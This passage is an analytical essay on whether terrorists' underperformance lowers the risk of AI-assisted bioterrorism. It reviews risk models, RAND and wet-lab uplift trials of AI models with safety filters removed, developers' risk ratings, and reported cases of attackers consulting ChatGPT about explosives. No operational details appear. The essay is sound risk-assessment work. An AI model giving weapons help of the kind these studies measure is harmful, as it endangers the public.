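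Hadshar warns that her data on the size of particular groups are often poor, that she chose the groups for convenience, and that calling something terrorism is a political act. Her rates range from 57 attacks per million among Northern Irish nationalists to 0.01 per million among active American environmentalists. She thinks the rate of attacks meant to wipe out humanity must be far lower than any general rate. She also considers it plausible that terrorism "isn't really about causing lots of deaths", but she cites Gwern's posts in a footnote to that remark, so this part of her case does not independently support his.

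Olvera gives two experts' rough estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that the number could reach tens of thousands, and Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how difficult one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

If 20,000 Americans have the ability, and they are as likely to commit a terrorist attack as the average Westerner, we would expect one attack from the whole group about every 170 years, and it would probably involve a gun or a bomb. With Montague's 70 people, we would expect one attack in nearly 50,000 years. This calculation is rough, because Hadshar counts attacks rather than attackers, and biologists may be more or less likely than average to commit one. Still, it suggests that there have been too few skilled people for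 us to expect a catastrophe even if they are no more restrained than anyone else, so we can't infer much about their motives from the record.

### Attackers who would leave no record

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that past terrorists are the wrong reference class. He accepts that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed only five people, but expects technology to bring in a different kind of attacker.

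He argues that causing a global pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent and money, partly because of AI and partly because more graduate students have the necessary skills. At some point, a small group could threaten everyone. That would attract omnicidal actors, such as people who believe that ending humanity would spare animals or prevent future suffering. They would see an attack that killed a few thousand people as pure harm, since it would bring their goal no closer. They would therefore wait until they could kill everyone, so they would not appear in a history of small attacks.

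The lack of attacks is consistent with omnicidal actors who are waiting, as the argument holds, but it is also consistent with there being none, so it doesn't support the claim that they exist. Kaufman suggests that omnicidal views are disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people who trust moral arithmetic, but he offers no data. Aum, the closest historical case, doesn't much resemble the patient idealist he describes. It had apocalyptic beliefs and carried out attacks that could never have ended humanity.

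On LessWrong, one critic doubted that many plausible attackers want everyone dead, and said the danger depends on how much organization an attack requires. If it takes a large institution, there may be no candidates. If it takes a small, disciplined group, there may be a few, and if any disturbed individual could do it on a whim, "then we have a problem." The critic thought the first case was closer to reality. Kaufman replied that without new safeguards, one smart and dedicated person would eventually be enough, "perhaps another Kaczynski". They disagree more about how hard such an attack will be in the future than about human nature.

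Other commenters thought Kaufman was worrying about the wrong people. One pointed out that the anthrax attacker, on the FBI's account, was someone whose job was to defend against such attacks, and argued that experts with access to top laboratories are more dangerous than amateurs with chatbots. Kaufman agreed that this is true today but expects it to change, because the ability to do biology is spreading quickly while the number of people at top laboratories stays roughly constant. The critic who doubted that there are many potential attackers added that large institutions are far more likely to kill millions, by accident or on purpose, though they would almost never try to kill everyone. The anthrax case supports the point about insiders, but one case can't show how much of the risk comes from them rather than from outsiders.

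The same critic suspected "dramatic bias" in the focus on extinction, and asked why a disease that killed 5 percent of people would not be bad enough. Planning for a lone fanatic who wants total extinction could draw attention away from governments, careless researchers and smaller disasters. Kaufman answered that his proposed defenses, such as screening orders for dangerous genetic material and improving protective equipment, would also help against smaller outbreaks. This addresses the worry about wasted effort better than the doubt about how likely an extinction attack is. He declined to explain why he thinks a pathogen capable of extinction is feasible, because the details could be dangerous, and instead referred readers to the judgment of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. He conceded that people who distrust experts who keep their reasons private should be more skeptical than he is.

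### Telling a missing motive from a missing ability

Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or other airborne biological weapons, Aum's program and the 2001 letters. If people lacked only the ability, we might expect many serious attempts that failed. The small number suggests that few people have wanted such an attack enough to work for it, but this is not conclusive, because difficulty also discourages people from starting.

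Better evidence would come from the period before an attack is attempted. Captured documents and interviews like those Danzig's team conducted can show whether a group considered biological weapons and why it dropped them. The second explanation would gain support if the group found them too difficult, and the third if it feared its supporters would never forgive it. Records of suspicious orders that suppliers refused would reveal people who had the motive but never attacked. Surveys could ask how many people wish for human extinction, though as Hadshar observes, it is easier to say such things than to act on them.

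Another test is whether attempts stay rare as many more people become able to carry out an attack. If attempts do stay rare, a lack of motive is probably the reason. The absence of fatal attacks since 2001 is weak evidence for this, because at Hadshar's Western rate we would expect about 330,000 capable people to produce just one terrorist attack of any kind in a decade. The test would not work for the people Kaufman fears, who would make no attempt until they thought they could succeed.

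## What the argument implies for AI help with biological weapons

If terrorists do far less harm than they could, AI help might matter very little or a great deal, depending on the reason. If hardly anyone wants mass death, few people would ask a chatbot to help cause it. If plenty of people want it but are too incompetent to cause it, they have more to gain from a chatbot's advice than capable people do. If terrorists mostly want company and status, they have little use for a deadlier plan, though a chatbot might give an isolated person the encouragement that friends would otherwise provide.

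### The dispute over RAND's planning study

LessWrong readers encountered this problem when discussing the RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, which tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. Teams of researchers played the attackers, some with only the internet and others with one of two 2023 language models as well. Experts graded the plans for feasibility, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between teams with and without AI. Those models are long obsolete, but the argument about the result still matters.

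One reader accepted that AI had not helped RAND's researchers, but asked whether the same was true of "actual terrorists, who are notoriously incompetent", and linked to Gwern's companion essay. Another replied that Gwern argues terrorists aren't trying to kill as many people as possible, but he makes no claim about their scientific ability. The first reader agreed that this was Gwern's main point, but noted that the essay also describes many impulsive, badly prepared attackers who choose difficult methods when better ones are available.

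The second reader was right about Gwern's thesis, but the first found a weakness in the experiment, because a test on capable researchers doesn't measure how much AI would help less capable people. The first reader also suggested that a group of friends might include "one earnest terrorist", or that a chatbot might encourage someone to act while suggesting a more effective plan. AI might let such a person act without companions who prefer something more exciting.

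*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as a serious possibility that chatbots could encourage people to become terrorists. Recruits have often needed a friend or a charismatic recruiter, and a chatbot could imitate one by validating their grievances and talking with them for months. The brief also cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists. Gwern's doubts about the influence of distant online friends seem to apply even more strongly to chatbots.

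In a similar debate on the EA Forum, one commenter thought that readers there overrate what attackers can piece together unaided, because information that seems easy to get for people who read scientific papers for pleasure may not be accessible to a typical terrorist. A skeptic answered that anyone who couldn't find a protocol couldn't understand it either, and would also lack the skills and equipment. Another reader suggested imagining "a helpful amoral virologist" who could explain each step and answer questions. Experiments can partly show how much such an adviser would add, and researchers have begun to run them in laboratories.

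### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, estimated how much AI could raise the risk that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people who have suitable education and enough money by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would kill at least 10,000 people.

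He compares today's risk with the risk if AI passed two thresholds. The first is enabling another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is enabling novices to write attack plans that experts would grade at seven out of nine, compared with an average of 3.5 for the internet-only teams in RAND's study. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

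Suppose we conclude from Gwern's argument that only a tenth as many capable people would try. The chance of an attack then falls tenfold, to about 0.015 percent without AI and 0.1 percent with it, so AI still multiplies the risk by seven. However, the expected extra deaths from AI fall from 12,000 a year to 1,200. It could therefore be true both that AI makes an attack seven times likelier and that the danger is small.

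The increase stays sevenfold only because this example cuts willingness equally in both scenarios. But Righetti assumes AI would change willingness for some groups. In his estimates, science graduates and the general public would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI made success more likely, while biologists with doctorates would be no more likely to try. The table shows his central estimates under different assumptions about willingness, along with his reviewers' estimates.

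| Assumption | Yearly chance without AI help | Yearly chance with AI help | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central estimate | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 times |
| A tenth as many people would try | 0.015% | 0.1% | 7 times |
| AI makes nobody more willing | 0.15% | 0.6% | 4 times |
| AI makes non-specialists ten times as willing | 0.15% | 4.4% | 29 times |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |

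Righetti's doubling depends on potential attackers responding to their chances of success. Gwern's argument implies that terrorists mostly don't, so a reader who agrees with it might prefer the fourfold increase. But if chatbots can replace the friends who draw people into violence, willingness could rise for a different reason. I know of no evidence for a tenfold rise and include it only to show how sensitive the result is.

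AI also changes who the likely attacker is. In the model's central estimates, people without a doctorate in biology account for about a quarter of the risk today and about four fifths with AI help. Gwern's evidence is about ordinary terrorists, so it applies more to the future attackers in the model than to the present ones.

### Counting underperformance twice

Righetti based his figure for willingness on past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, plots to kill US presidents, the size of extremist movements and a survey of forecasters. A count of past attempts already leaves out people who were too comfortable, too sociable or too unimaginative to try, so lowering it because terrorists underperform would exclude the same people twice.

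Righetti cites Gwern as one reason to expect few attempts, and accounts for underperformance in other parts of the model too. To estimate how many attackers would overcome the practical obstacles, he uses the share of terrorist attacks that kill anyone, which is only 25 percent in Europe and 11 percent in the United States. He also assumes that of the people willing to work on a virus for one month, about 16 percent would continue for six months and 8 percent for a year. AI would therefore have to help impatient people succeed quickly, which is harder than helping a few persistent ones.

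There is a better reason to think the willingness figure is too high. Righetti's main text gives a rate of 32 presidential assassination plots per 400 million person-years, while his appendix gives one. The appendix is correct, since there were 32 plots in roughly 80 years among an average of 175 million adults. In the appendix, he also concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously attempt epidemic terrorism in a given year. The model uses one in 33 million for science graduates, 30 times higher.

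Some of that gap may be deliberate, because Righetti thinks public records miss many plots. Still, his central figures imply that two or three people worldwide begin serious work on an epidemic virus each year. The database he consulted lists 48 people who sought any biological agent between 1993 and 2024, and most of them wanted toxins rather than anything contagious. A tenfold cut is therefore quite plausible, but the record of attempts supports it better than Gwern's theory does.

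Righetti's uncertainty is wide enough to include such a cut. His 90 percent range is 0.02 to 1.4 percent a year without AI help and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median ranges were 0.01 to 1 percent without AI help and 0.1 to 3.3 percent with it. They had first read a draft with his reasoning, so their agreement with him is weaker support than if they had worked independently.

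### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Righetti was also a senior author of the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only towards the end.

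Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which together imitate the production of a virus. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

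This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect that would still matter. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the upper end of the margin of error, about 17 percent of AI users would succeed, so the result doesn't quite rule out the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario.

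The trial also bears on whether AI helps the least capable people most. On the one task with enough successes to analyze, the researchers found no sign that AI's benefit depended on participants' reasoning ability or experience in biology. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But all the participants were novices, most were undergraduates, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. An impulsive attacker might be much less diligent.

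OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. One explanation for the poor laboratory results is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result may already understate what AI can do for a beginner.

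Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports them. More than half of the control group succeeded at growing cells, though the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a teacher. But overall success rates were low, which shows that succeeding at one step is far from completing the whole process.

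AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times what it was without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers.

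That would shift attention from incompetent terrorists to trained people with a motive. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research with potential weapons uses. These cases show that people with relevant skills bring risky work to chatbots, but doing research that could help make a weapon is not evidence of wanting one.

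### Newer tests and developers' risk ratings

More recent human trials have been smaller or less realistic. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival model. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection wanted to know how much risk Beam would add when people could already use Kimi K3. This comparison is sensible, but if each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

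Developers have treated the danger as serious without waiting for conclusive trials. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. In its own trial, people using the model had scored 2.53 times as high on a planning task as people without it. Anthropic called the decision a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating for biological capability that July and gave GPT-5 the same rating in August. These ratings concern only what the models can do, so they don't contradict Gwern's account of terrorists' motives.

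A large increase in skill also may not increase attacks by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future version of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably think much of the risk depends on things a laboratory test of novices doesn't measure.

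### Help with ordinary attacks

AI may help terrorists more with the weapons they already use than with biological weapons. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that AI companies worry too much about weapons of mass destruction and too little about guns and explosives. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, and many of their attacks fail because of technical incompetence or poor logistics. Even modest help could therefore lead to many deaths. Brobst compares similar attacks with very different death tolls and attributes most of the difference to knowledge and planning, though the attackers also differed in numbers, resources and luck.

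Several attackers have reportedly used chatbots. Police described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. The bomber, a serving soldier, was the only person who died. In a charge sheet cited by CSIS, Indian investigators say that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making explosives. Breaking Defense reports that Islamic State operatives have asked AI for help with bombs, that Boko Haram has used it to plan attacks, and that a Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026.

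These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not how much the chatbots helped. Many people now ask AI about almost everything, and some of these attackers might have found the same information elsewhere. CSIS expects AI to help less skilled attackers only modestly, since it can't give them practical experience or remove the stress of carrying out an attack. Groups that can't risk failure also tend to use proven methods, and CSIS notes that guns and several kinds of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

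If Gwern is right, better information will change even conventional terrorism less than Brobst fears, because terrorists already ignore simple methods that require no expert advice. But Davis Kingsley suggests that attackers are good at copying and bad at inventing. If so, a chatbot could help them more than Gwern's argument implies, since it could offer ideas as well as instructions. Still, the history of vehicle attacks suggests that a widely reported example may persuade more people than a chatbot's private suggestion would.

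Righetti notes that some people with beliefs that might justify an epidemic have already experimented with AI, and cites the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The bomber believed that people should not be brought into existence, which is the kind of ideology that worries Jeff Kaufman, and investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He attacked one building with a conventional bomb and killed only himself, whereas Kaufman expects people with such beliefs to wait until they can kill everyone.
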